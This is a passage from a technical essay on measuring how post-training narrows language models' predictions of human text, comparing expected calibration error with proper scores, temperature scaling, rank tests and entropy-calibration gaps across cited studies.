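ECE is not a proper score either. On a finite test, a model that assigns each answer its true probability will normally have an ECE above zero, while a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy on the test will have an ECE of exactly zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes this objection and contrasts ECE with the Brier score, which is proper. A developer who selected models by ECE alone could choose one that had discarded useful information.

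### What a proper score contains besides calibration

Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into separate parts, and Bröcker extended the split to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. As before, L(p, q) is the expected loss of forecast p when outcomes follow q, and d(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(q, q) is the extra expected loss from forecasting p instead of q. S is the model's forecast, C is the distribution of outcomes in the cases where the model makes that forecast, and q̄ is the distribution of outcomes over all cases.

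In the cases where the model forecasts S, its expected loss is

L(S, C) = L(C, C) + d(S, C).

Now imagine a forecaster who states q̄ every time. In the same cases, this forecaster's expected loss is

L(q̄, C) = L(C, C) + d(q̄, C).

Averaged over all cases, the left side becomes L(q̄, q̄), because the forecast never changes and the average of C is q̄. The average of L(C, C) is therefore L(q̄, q̄) minus the average of d(q̄, C). Putting this into the first equation gives

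average loss = L(q̄, q̄) − average d(q̄, C) + average d(S, C).

These terms are uncertainty, resolution and calibration. Uncertainty is the loss from predicting only the overall frequencies. Resolution is the improvement available from separating cases whose outcomes differ. The calibration term is the penalty for probabilities that don't match the frequencies, so it is zero for a calibrated model.

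Suppose a model forecasts whether the next reply in a forum thread will begin by disagreeing. Half the threads are about politics, where 70% of replies begin that way, and half are about cooking, where 10% do, so the overall frequency is 40%. The table uses the squared error of the probability of "yes", which is half the Brier score defined earlier.

| Forecaster | Politics | Cooking | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration | Squared error | ECE |
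|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | .70 | .10 | .240 | .090 | 0 | .150 | 0 |
| Overconfident | .90 | .02 | .240 | .090 | .023 | .173 | .14 |
| Base rate | .40 | .40 | .240 | 0 | 0 | .240 | 0 |

Squared error ranks the overconfident forecaster well ahead of the one that always states the base rate, because the overconfident forecaster still correctly predicts more quarrelling in political threads. Log loss gives the same order, with 0.468 nats for the informed forecaster, 0.587 for the overconfident one and 0.673 for the base rate. ECE ranks the overconfident forecaster last and gives the other two the same score.

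### Hiding a loss behind the base rate

If post-training turned the informed forecaster into the base-rate forecaster, the model would lose all its resolution, but its ECE would stay at zero. Similarly, when a researcher simulates survey respondents, a post-trained model that gives every person the population's average answers can be perfectly calibrated, even if the base model could tell one person's opinions from another's.

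This also happens with real models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They proposed each of the four options in turn, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the word "true". Since one option in four is correct, a model that assigned 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of .1875.

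| Model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 0 | .188 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | .021 | .188 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | .027 | .099 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned, no chat template | .074 | .103 |

Gemma has the lowest ECE of the three real models, but its Brier score is no better than the constant forecast's because it hardly separated correct options from incorrect ones in this test. The tuned Llama model has more than three times Gemma's ECE but is a far better forecaster. Tuning harmed Llama's calibration but left intact most of its ability to separate correct options from incorrect ones.

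### Errors that cancel between genres

Pooling genres can also hide narrowing. Suppose a model picks which of several endings a person wrote, on a test with equal numbers of encyclopedia articles and stories. Its top choice is right 95% of the time for the articles and 65% of the time for the stories. Before tuning, its confidence is .95 for the articles and .65 for the stories, so its ECE is zero.

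After tuning, the model makes the same choices but always states a confidence of .80. Overall accuracy is (.95 + .65)/2 = .80, so the pooled ECE is still zero, although each genre is off by .15. The model has narrowed on stories, where it now gives a probability of 20% to endings that people write 35% of the time. The pooled figure hides this because the model is underconfident by the same amount on encyclopedia articles.

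The test misses what Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the grouping term, which is the loss from giving the same forecast in cases that the available information could have separated. Here it is 0.0225 in squared error and 0.077 nats in log loss.

Reporting ECE separately for each genre would reveal the error of .15. But errors can also cancel within a genre, for example if a model is overconfident about experimental fiction and underconfident about detective stories. With proper scores, we don't have to guess the relevant groups in advance, because the extra loss from miscalibration enters the average whichever cases it comes from.

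### Early studies of calibration and tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the first large study, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It mainly studied base models, which were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". They calculated ECE using only the model's top answer to each question, and sorted these answers into ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

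A brief test found that models were poorly calibrated after RLHF, and that changing the temperature largely fixed this. The targets were correct answers to questions, so the study shows that RLHF distorted the models' confidence in being right. It didn't measure how well either version predicted what people would write.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the same report as evidence that RLHF harmed calibration, so accuracy can reveal little about a change in calibration. The average also hides larger changes on individual exams. The score on the math part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, while the quantitative score on the GRE, an exam for graduate school, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%.

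Zhu and colleagues went beyond the usual focus on question answering. They tested models on predicting a randomly chosen token in the Pile (a large collection of English text), predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. On the Pile, every Pythia model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had an ECE below .10, and the smallest and largest differed only slightly. As one of these models trained, its ECE soon settled at a low level while its accuracy kept rising.

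This is expected from the split of a proper score. A model with 12 billion parameters predicts text much better than one with 70 million, but most of the improvement is in resolution, which ECE doesn't measure. If ECE barely changes between those two models, it could also barely change when a model loses much of its predictive ability.

Zhu and colleagues then tuned LLaMA 7B and found that instruction tuning generally worsened its calibration on all three tasks. Machine-written instructions harmed calibration more than conversations written by volunteers did, and longer tuning usually increased the harm. RLHF after instruction tuning caused no significant further harm. The test on ordinary text counted a prediction as correct only if the model's token matched the writer's, so it didn't measure how the model divided its probability among the other tokens people might use.

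### Calibration for meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues made the largest comparison, running more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, while many of the tuned ones were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

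One comparison follows a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from its base version through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimization (DPO). The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated on full-sentence answers, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on log loss, which both pretraining and SFT minimise. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer in those cases. A model that can learn this adjustment should therefore make it during training. DPO doesn't minimise a proper score, so it provides no such incentive.

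This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning did most of the harm to calibration and RLHF added little. But the two studies differ. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA for three passes over a small dataset, which gives a model more opportunity to overfit the demonstrations. Minimizing log loss on a narrow set of demonstrations also doesn't guarantee calibration on different text. Their reinforcement learning adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have limited its effect. Each study follows a single line of models, so neither can establish which stage usually harms calibration most.

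Reasoning before answering complicates the comparison. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base models were underconfident after step-by-step reasoning. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples than its accuracy warranted. Tuned models were also underconfident on this set after reasoning, but they were overconfident on a harder set, so an ECE pooled over both sets could hide both errors.

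Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered without reasoning. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Like the Pythia results, this shows that calibration is a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

### Overconfidence in recent models

Instruction tuning also worsens calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Without a chat template, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but raised ECE from .062 to .193 and the Brier score from .153 to .217. Adding the chat template raised ECE further, to .220, so most of the increase in ECE came from tuning itself.

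The paper describes these figures as pooling all four options, but some of the Brier scores are too high for that. Gemma 3 4B scored .416 with an accuracy of 58%, while the pooled method could give at most about .32 at that accuracy. The figures probably describe only the top answer. In that case, the tuned Gemma model would have scored better with a constant confidence of 58%, which gives a Brier score of .243.

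*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured narrowing more directly, using the entropy of each model's probabilities over the answer options, scaled so that zero means certainty and one means an even spread. Across three pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests, tuning lowered entropy and raised ECE in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%, while its entropy fell from .430 to .131 and its ECE rose from .044 to .213. ECE detects this kind of narrowing well because the model put more probability on its top answers without getting more of them right.

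In the same study, the results were different when the models stated their confidence as a number. The ECE of that confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons. On a test of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 82.2% both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Its ECE fell from .330 to .085. Nearly all of both ECE figures comes from the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the improvement is not evidence that the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

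Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence as the probability of "true", as a percentage, and as a phrase such as "somewhat high". On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, and ECE was .10 to .26 higher. When the models judged each of four mutually exclusive options as their own answer, their confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

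The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems, on questions about common misconceptions and in a smaller test of GPT-5.2. Part of a tuned model's measured overconfidence therefore comes from how the researcher asks. Moving an answer from one speaker to the other changes the ECE but not the model's weights, so a high ECE for stated confidence doesn't directly measure what post-training removed. These tests measure how a model judges finished answers, and those judgements may differ from the probabilities it assigns to a person's next word.

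Developers seldom publish even the simpler calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results.

### When ECE detects the damage

Most of these studies use the correct answer as the target. But predicting people also means giving some probability to their mistakes, such as the participant's rejection of "seaplane". Testing this requires using people's actual responses as the target, as Spectrum Suite does.

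With the right target, ECE is good at detecting a common kind of damage, where post-training raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy across most of the test. If ECE then clearly rises on the same questions with the same bins, that is strong evidence that the model's probabilities have become less trustworthy. The model could still forecast better overall if its resolution improved enough to outweigh the worse calibration.

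A stable or falling ECE is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no adjustment to its top answer's probability, based only on that probability, would reduce its log loss. This doesn't cover moving probability from "Best" back to "Regards" and "Cheers", or lowering confidence on stories while raising it on encyclopedia articles. Both changes would reduce log loss, but ECE can be zero even when they are needed.

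## Telling overconfidence from lost information

A tuned model can have a positive excess log loss for two reasons. It may still rank the possible continuations as well as its base model did, but give the top ones too much probability. Or its ranking may have become worse, so that it ranks the words people choose lower than the base model did. Users can correct the first problem by adjusting a single number, the temperature, but correcting the second requires more training or a return to the base model.

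### Splitting the loss with a fitted temperature

Temperature changes how sharp a forecast is without changing its order, so it can help to separate the two. For each genre, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the human texts into a fitting set and a test set, keeping each author's texts together.
2. On the fitting set, find the temperature that gives the tuned model its lowest log loss, and do the same for the base model.
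3. Score both models on the test set at those temperatures.
4. Subtract the base model's loss from the tuned model's. This is the unrecovered loss. The rest of the original excess is recoverable.

The base model gets its own temperature because its predictions may also be slightly too sharp or too flat on the genre. Adjusting only the tuned model would give it an advantage unrelated to undoing post-training.

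Finding the temperature is easy. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, point out that log loss is a convex function of β = 1/T, so a program can find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval until the slope is zero. The slope is the average, over all tokens in the fitting set, of

Σ p_β(i) ln p(i) − ln p(y),

where p is the model's original forecast, p_β the rescaled one and y the token the person wrote. If the slope at T = 1 is positive, the model is too sharp for this text and the best temperature is above 1.

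In the earlier example, people end emails with "Thanks", "Best", "Regards" and "Cheers" 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the narrowed model gives these sign-offs probabilities of .90, .08, .019 and .001. The last row of the table shows a second tuned model that swaps the first two probabilities, giving .90 to "Best" and .08 to "Thanks". Losses are in nats, and the lowest possible loss is the entropy, 1.142.

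| Forecast | Loss at T = 1 | Best T | Loss at best T | Recoverable | Unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.144 | 0.9 | 1.142 | | |
| Narrowed | 1.750 | 3.2 | 1.150 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Narrowed, top two swapped | 2.234 | 4.9 | 1.274 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

At a temperature of 3.2, the narrowed forecast becomes .53, .25, .16 and .06, which is close to what people write. Nearly all of its excess loss came from overconfidence. The swapped forecast becomes .43 for "Best", .26 for "Thanks", .20 for "Regards" and .11 for "Cheers". Its most likely word is still wrong, and it is now flatter than the human distribution, because flattening also reduces the loss from a wrong order. A high fitted temperature can therefore reflect a wrong order as well as overconfidence.

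Fitting a temperature can never leave a model much worse than even guessing, since a very high temperature makes every option equally likely. The tuned version of Gemma had one of the largest losses in Spectrum Suite, 10.5 nats on political opinion questions with seven options. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the seven valid answers and then fitting a temperature would bring that loss down to the level of even guessing, about 1.95 nats, or less. At least 8.5 of the 10.5 nats can therefore be removed without retraining. But a model whose fitted loss is close to 1.95 still predicts people's opinions hardly better than even guessing, so researchers should report the fitted loss next to the loss from even guessing.

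### What one temperature cannot repair

Berta and colleagues give an exact definition of what a correction could achieve in principle. Let g be any rule that replaces one forecast with another. The loss that remains after the best possible rule,

min over g of the loss of g(forecast),

is the model's refinement error, and the loss that the rule removes is its calibration error. These correspond to the split of a proper score in the previous section, with resolution and uncertainty combined into one term.

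A rule other than temperature scaling may still recover some of the remaining loss. If the second tuned model always swaps the probabilities of "Thanks" and "Best", its ranking is wrong but the information is still there, so a rule that swaps them back and then flattens the forecast would remove almost all of the 0.13 nats.

The forum example from the previous section shows a real loss of information. No rule for adjusting forecasts can help the forecaster who always says 40%, because the forecast is the same for political and cooking threads. A temperature of about 2 improves the overconfident forecaster's score from 0.587 to 0.473 nats, close to the informed forecaster's 0.468.

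Searching for the best rule of any kind would make the measure useless on real text. A forecast over 32,000 tokens is almost never identical in two contexts, so a sufficiently flexible rule could map each forecast to the right answer. Every model would then appear to have lost no information. Berta and colleagues note that, in practice, larger families of rules can correct more complicated errors but overfit the fitting set more easily. They find temperature scaling a good compromise for neural networks, though their evidence comes mostly from classifying images and tabular data.

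A single temperature may not suit every position in a text. Suppose half of a genre's tokens have the narrowed forecast from the table and the other half still have the base model's forecast. The best shared temperature is about 2.6 and leaves an average loss of 1.20 nats, while two separate temperatures would leave 1.15. The 0.05-nat difference would count as unrecovered, although both forecasts rank all four sign-offs correctly.

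Baldelli and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried raising the temperature as a low-compute alternative to training models to draw random numbers. Raising Qwen3 14B's temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from the target distribution only from 0.246 to 0.209. Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS 20B stopped reliably producing valid numbers at a temperature of 1.5, presumably because the higher temperature also made tokens that should have been certain, such as those that end the number, less likely. For ten of the twelve models, choosing the best temperature for each prompt with hindsight still did worse than training.

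In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small component, added to the model, to predict a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved calibration after RLHF by 10 to 50% or more compared with earlier methods. A researcher could use the same idea to split excess log loss into overconfidence and lost information, and it would probably recover more of the loss than one temperature per genre. The base and post-trained models would both need the same correction, fitted to the same text.

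*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tested a Llama model on questions with known distributions of answers. The average distance between the model's answers and the target was 0.22. Fitting one temperature to the whole dataset reduced it to 0.17, and fitting a separate temperature to each question reduced it to 0.11. The 0.11 figure is optimistic because fitting a temperature to a question requires knowing its answers in advance. Even so, half of the original distance remained, and flattening or sharpening the model's distribution could not remove it.

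Applying temperature to whole texts gives different results from applying it to each token. Suppose a model begins half of its sign-offs with "Kind", always followed by "regards", and half with "Yours", followed equally often by "truly", "sincerely", "faithfully" or "ever". Applying a temperature of 2 to each token changes nothing, because every choice is either certain or evenly split. Applying it to the five complete sign-offs lowers "Kind regards" from 50% to 33% and raises each of the others from 12.5% to 17%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token does not account for how many continuations could follow or how probable they are. Whole-text temperature would require a sum over all possible texts, so the practical procedure adjusts each token, and its results apply only to per-token correction.

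Raising the temperature to repair the loss may also introduce a new error. As *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) explains, a higher temperature tends to pull the average answer on an ordered scale towards the middle. The simulated respondents then become more moderate as well as more varied. For example, if a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of .01, .02, .07, .20 and .70 at a temperature of 1, its average answer is 4.56, but at a temperature of 2 the average falls to 3.99.

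### Where a single temperature has worked

The idea that post-training mostly sharpens a model goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF models by setting the temperature to 2.5. The same value worked on several separate tests. They also mentioned a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a low temperature. They warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort a model in ways that temperature couldn't repair.

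More recent models need very different corrections. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so it would be a mistake to borrow a temperature from another model or an older paper. Fitting one temperature per model cut expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, with little variation across 20 random splits of the data. It did not change the models' false alarms, their misses or their ranking of items by confidence.

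Both studies used a correct answer or label as the target. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) is closer to predicting people, because it fitted temperatures to the distribution of students' answers on test questions, including the wrong ones. The larger models put almost all their probability on one option and needed higher temperatures. The models' probabilities of a correct response were much more similar to each other than to the share of people who answered correctly, so the models and people differed in which questions were hard for them. Temperature can't do much to correct this difference, because it applies equally to every question.

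### Tests of the ranking itself

Another approach is to look only at how a model ranks the possible words, not at their probabilities, because changing the temperature doesn't affect the ranking. Li and colleagues used a version of Shannon's guessing game to do this. They gave Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat story passages from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word, and counted the wrong guesses each model ranked above the right one.

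| Model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, after RLHF | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| Llama 2 70B, after RLHF | 66.5% | 8.64 |

Both tuned models rank the right word lower on average, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for their higher loss. If an exact match counts as zero wrong guesses, the 7B model made about 24 wrong guesses per missed word before tuning and 23 after, so its average ranking worsened because it missed more often. The 70B model missed about as often as before, so its top-1 accuracy would barely change, but its wrong guesses per missed word rose from 19 to 26.

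These results come from two old model families and one kind of text. The smaller base model unexpectedly has slightly more exact matches than the larger one, which suggests that small differences in that column mean little. A few very bad misses can heavily affect an average rank. A chat model may also rank words badly because a bare story is an unusual input for it, in which case a better prompt might partly restore the ranking.

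Binz and colleagues made a similar check on Psych-201, their collection of psychology experiments. On the experiments with discrete choices, the models' top choices matched people's responses less often after tuning, in all three model families. So the tuned models don't predict people worse only because their outputs are more deterministic while people are noisy. That alone would have left their top choices unchanged.

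This rules out determinism as the only cause. It doesn't show how much of the gap determinism explains, because accuracy reflects whether the top choice changed, not how much the change increased log loss. Gemma lost two points of accuracy and several nats of likelihood on political opinions, and overconfidence could account for nearly all of the lost nats. Unchanged accuracy wouldn't rule out lost information either, because the ranking below the top choice could still have become worse, as it did for Llama 2 70B.

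Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in two-player games, which covered bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and what people did, and the base model scored higher in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Correlation is less sensitive to overconfidence than log loss, because stretching all the probabilities evenly doesn't affect it, although pushing them nearly to 0 and 1 can lower it.

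The post-trained models won by about four to one on games played only once, and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to play, which helps when people do play that way and hurts when they retaliate or return favours. Because the change helps in one setting and hurts in the other, it looks more like a shift in which action the model favours than simple sharpening. A temperature fitted to the repeated games would not undo that shift.

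### Retraining a tuned model on human text

Even when a model's ranking gets worse, its weights may still contain knowledge that its output doesn't use. To test this, Li and colleagues trained both the base and the RLHF models further on the training portion of each text collection, then measured perplexity again. The RLHF models still had higher perplexity than their base models on every kind of text, including chat logs.

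Further training on human text minimises log loss, and uniform overconfidence is about the easiest error for such training to remove. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why base models are well calibrated. The gap that remained after the extra training is therefore probably not a temperature problem. It may not be permanent, though, because the experiment covers only one amount of training, and Li and colleagues claim only that recovering the lost ability is not trivial.

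Other work suggests that much of the base model's behaviour returns quickly. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) used models saved at successive points during fine-tuning to compare training towards the next stage with training back towards an earlier one. Training loss was lower going back for every model and dataset tested. The paper also reports that post-trained models return quickly to the pretraining distribution when trained in the opposite direction.

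The best-known attempt to fully reverse post-training used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released only in its post-trained form. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, first tried to get base-like text from it with prompts and failed. He then added weights to three of its layers, equal to about 0.3% of the model's total, and trained them on some 20,000 web documents. The resulting model continued ordinary text, no longer reasoned step by step, and reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried.

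Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", and does not claim to have recovered its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error, because doing so requires the original base model's log loss. The new model also retains some assistant behavior. It sometimes answers like a polite chatbot when a prompt is laid out as a dialogue, and it can still reason inside the old chat template. Natural-looking text is weak evidence of a recovered distribution, because a model can write convincing web pages and still give too little probability to many of the pages people write.

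### Prompts and openings

Prompting would be a simpler way to bring back the base model's predictions, but it did little in the strategic games. Shapira and colleagues tried several wordings of the task, such as asking the model to predict what a human would do or describing the player as selfish, naive or emotional. Across the ten wordings that gave usable results on bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Even when the prompt asked for a prediction of human behaviour, they won 105 to 3. In the main experiment, the base models' lead shrank from about 10:1 to about 5:1 when both models got the same format, whether plain text or the chat template. Format therefore explains some of the lead, and the rest comes from the weights.

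The opening of a text can have a larger effect than an instruction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared Olmo 3 7B before and after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 41.7% of the problems at the first attempt, and the trained model solved 75.1%. The trained model solved only 43.7% when it had to continue an opening written by the base model, while the base model solved 77.7% when it continued the trained model's opening. The two models' next-token predictions also differed most at the start of an answer, where reinforcement learning had made words such as "Okay" more likely.

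Much of the change from reinforcement learning in this model seems to be in how it begins an answer. Given a few words of context, it returns to roughly the base model's success rate. A test on human text supplies such context at every step, which may be one reason the losses are smaller on continuous prose than on survey answers. But the experiment didn't measure likelihood, so it doesn't show whether the model also predicts text as well as the base model when given that context.

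One could test recovery directly by applying Morris's method to a model with a public base version, such as Olmo 3, and giving the base version the same extra training on web pages. Comparing the two on fiction, forum posts and survey answers would be more informative than comparing them on web pages, which the tuned model could simply have learned again. If the tuned model also matched the base version on those other genres after retraining, without having seen any such text during it, the knowledge must have survived post-training.

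## Comparing a model's own uncertainty with its loss on human text

A model's probabilities determine its expected log loss, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over possible continuations. Comparing this expected loss with the model's actual loss on human text gives another test for narrowing. Outsiders who have the tuned model's probabilities can run this test without the base model.

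### The entropy gap

The implied loss is the model's entropy over its own generations, meaning the average surprisal, under the model, of text that the model itself generates. The entropy gap is

average of −ln p(text from the model) − average of −ln p(text from people).

A model with a gap of zero is "entropy calibrated". *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) explains that generated text tends to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when entropy is too low.

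In the earlier example of email sign-offs, the base model has an entropy of 1.176 nats and a log loss of 1.144, so its gap is +0.03. The narrowed model, which gives "Thanks" a probability of .90, has an entropy of 0.379 and a loss of 1.750, so its gap is −1.37. The gap shows the narrowing clearly for a single choice like this, but it can hide narrowing over a longer text, where a base model's gap is usually well above zero.

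*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that four language models had higher perplexity on their own text than on human text. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own, a difference in log loss of 0.95 nats per token.

### Why a base model's entropy climbs

Models train on human text, but when they generate, they continue from their own output, including any mistakes. One odd token makes the next few harder to predict, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

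Cao and colleagues use a simple model of this process. A generator behaves normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data, then switches to a much more uncertain distribution for the rest of the text. Suppose its entropy is 3 nats per token before the switch and 8 after, and each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the switch. Its average entropy is then 3.5 nats at the 100th token and 6.2 at the 1,000th. Log loss on human text doesn't climb like this, because the context at each step was written by a person.

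A low log loss does little to rule this out. Braverman and colleagues prove that if a slightly smoothed model is within ε nats per token of the true distribution, its gap per token can't exceed

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

for texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of M. With an error of only 0.001 nats, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this limit is 15.3 nats. The highest possible entropy per token is 10.8, so the limit rules out nothing.

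### Measurements on prose and code

Cao and colleagues measured the gap in 19 base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia articles from WikiText, stories from a Reddit writing forum (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). For each collection, they gave the models the first 128 tokens of each of 5,000 human texts, along with the story prompt or programming problem where there was one. The models then continued each text for up to 1,024 tokens.

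Log loss on the human texts stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy of the generated texts rose. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on the two prose collections.

The simple model predicts this result from the frequency of rare tokens. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^a, the chance of producing a token seen only once falls with the amount of training data m as m^(1/a − 1). In prose, a is close to 1, so the chance barely falls. Code has fewer rare tokens, so a is larger and the chance falls faster. The table compares the predicted exponent of m with the exponent of model size that best fits the measured gaps.

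| Text | a | Predicted power | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A power of −0.33 means scaling up tenfold roughly halves the gap. With a power of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The results' agreement with the prediction is encouraging, but Cao and colleagues caution that three collections are too few to establish the relationship.

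They speculate that the newer families do better because their developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. If so, part of the improvement could be narrowing that happened before post-training.

### How narrowing can close the gap

Lowering the temperature from 1 to values as low as 0.8 reduced the models' entropy and raised their log loss on human text. Instruction tuning did the same in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In the largest tuned models, the gap (entropy minus log loss) went from positive to negative, meaning they ended with too little entropy. Larger models tended to change more, though not in every family.

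Llama 3 was an exception, since tuning seemed to increase its calibration error. Other users had reported problems with these models, so Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer's configuration and hope to repeat the test. Pythia has no tuned version, so the evidence that tuning lowers the gap comes from two families out of three.

A lower gap can mean that a model has stopped writing nonsense or that it has stopped covering what people write. Suppose people end a kind of story in eight equally common ways. A base model gives each of these endings a probability of .10 and spreads the remaining .20 evenly over 1,000 nonsensical endings. The table compares this model with three possible results of tuning, in nats per ending.

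| Model | Human endings | Nonsense | Entropy | Log loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | eight at .10 | .20 | 3.55 | 2.30 | +1.24 |
| Cleaned | eight at .125 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Narrowed | two at .30, six at .05 | .10 | 2.54 | 2.55 | −0.01 |
| Narrowed further | two at .41, six at .03 | 0 | 1.36 | 2.85 | −1.49 |

The cleaned and narrowed models both have a gap of almost exactly zero, but their log losses differ. The cleaned model predicts human text better than the base model did, with a log loss of 2.08 nats. The narrowed model predicts it worse, at 2.55 nats, because tuning halved the probability it gives to six of the eight endings. A researcher who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that both kinds of tuning had fixed the model. The gap is still useful because it shows that the model in the last row is far too confident, which can't be seen from its log loss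 alone.

The change in the gap equals the change in entropy minus the excess log loss. If entropy stays the same, the gap falls when a model gets worse at predicting human text. For example, if a base model has a gap of +0.5 nats per token and tuning adds 0.5 nats per token to its loss without changing its entropy, the gap becomes zero and the tuned model is perfectly calibrated by this measure.

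Braverman and colleagues mention a model that ignores context and draws each word according to its overall frequency. Its entropy doesn't climb, because its predictions don't depend on earlier words, including its own mistakes. If its frequencies are right, its entropy equals its log loss, so its gap is zero even though it predicts very poorly. Similarly, a forecaster who always states the base rate has no calibration error.

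As with ECE, errors can cancel. For example, a tuned model may be overconfident at the start of each answer and underconfident by the end. Plotting entropy and log loss at each position, separately for each genre, would reveal such errors.

### Calibrating without raising log loss

Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy at the cost of a higher log loss, but this trade-off isn't inevitable. Braverman and colleagues prove it using whole-text temperature, which raises the model's probability p for each complete text to a power β and rescales the results. Choose the β that gives the lowest log loss on human text. At that point the slope of the loss is zero, and the slope works out as

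average of −ln p over human text − average of −ln p over the adjusted model's text.

The two averages are therefore equal. The adjusted model's surprisal for any text is β times the original surprisal plus a constant, so its averages over the two kinds of text are also equal, and its gap is zero. Its log loss can't be higher than the original model's, because the original model (β = 1) was one of the options.

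Nobody can compute whole-text temperature in practice, so Cao and colleagues replace it with an adjustment to one token at a time. They multiply each token's probability, raised to the power 1 + α, by

e^(−α × future entropy),

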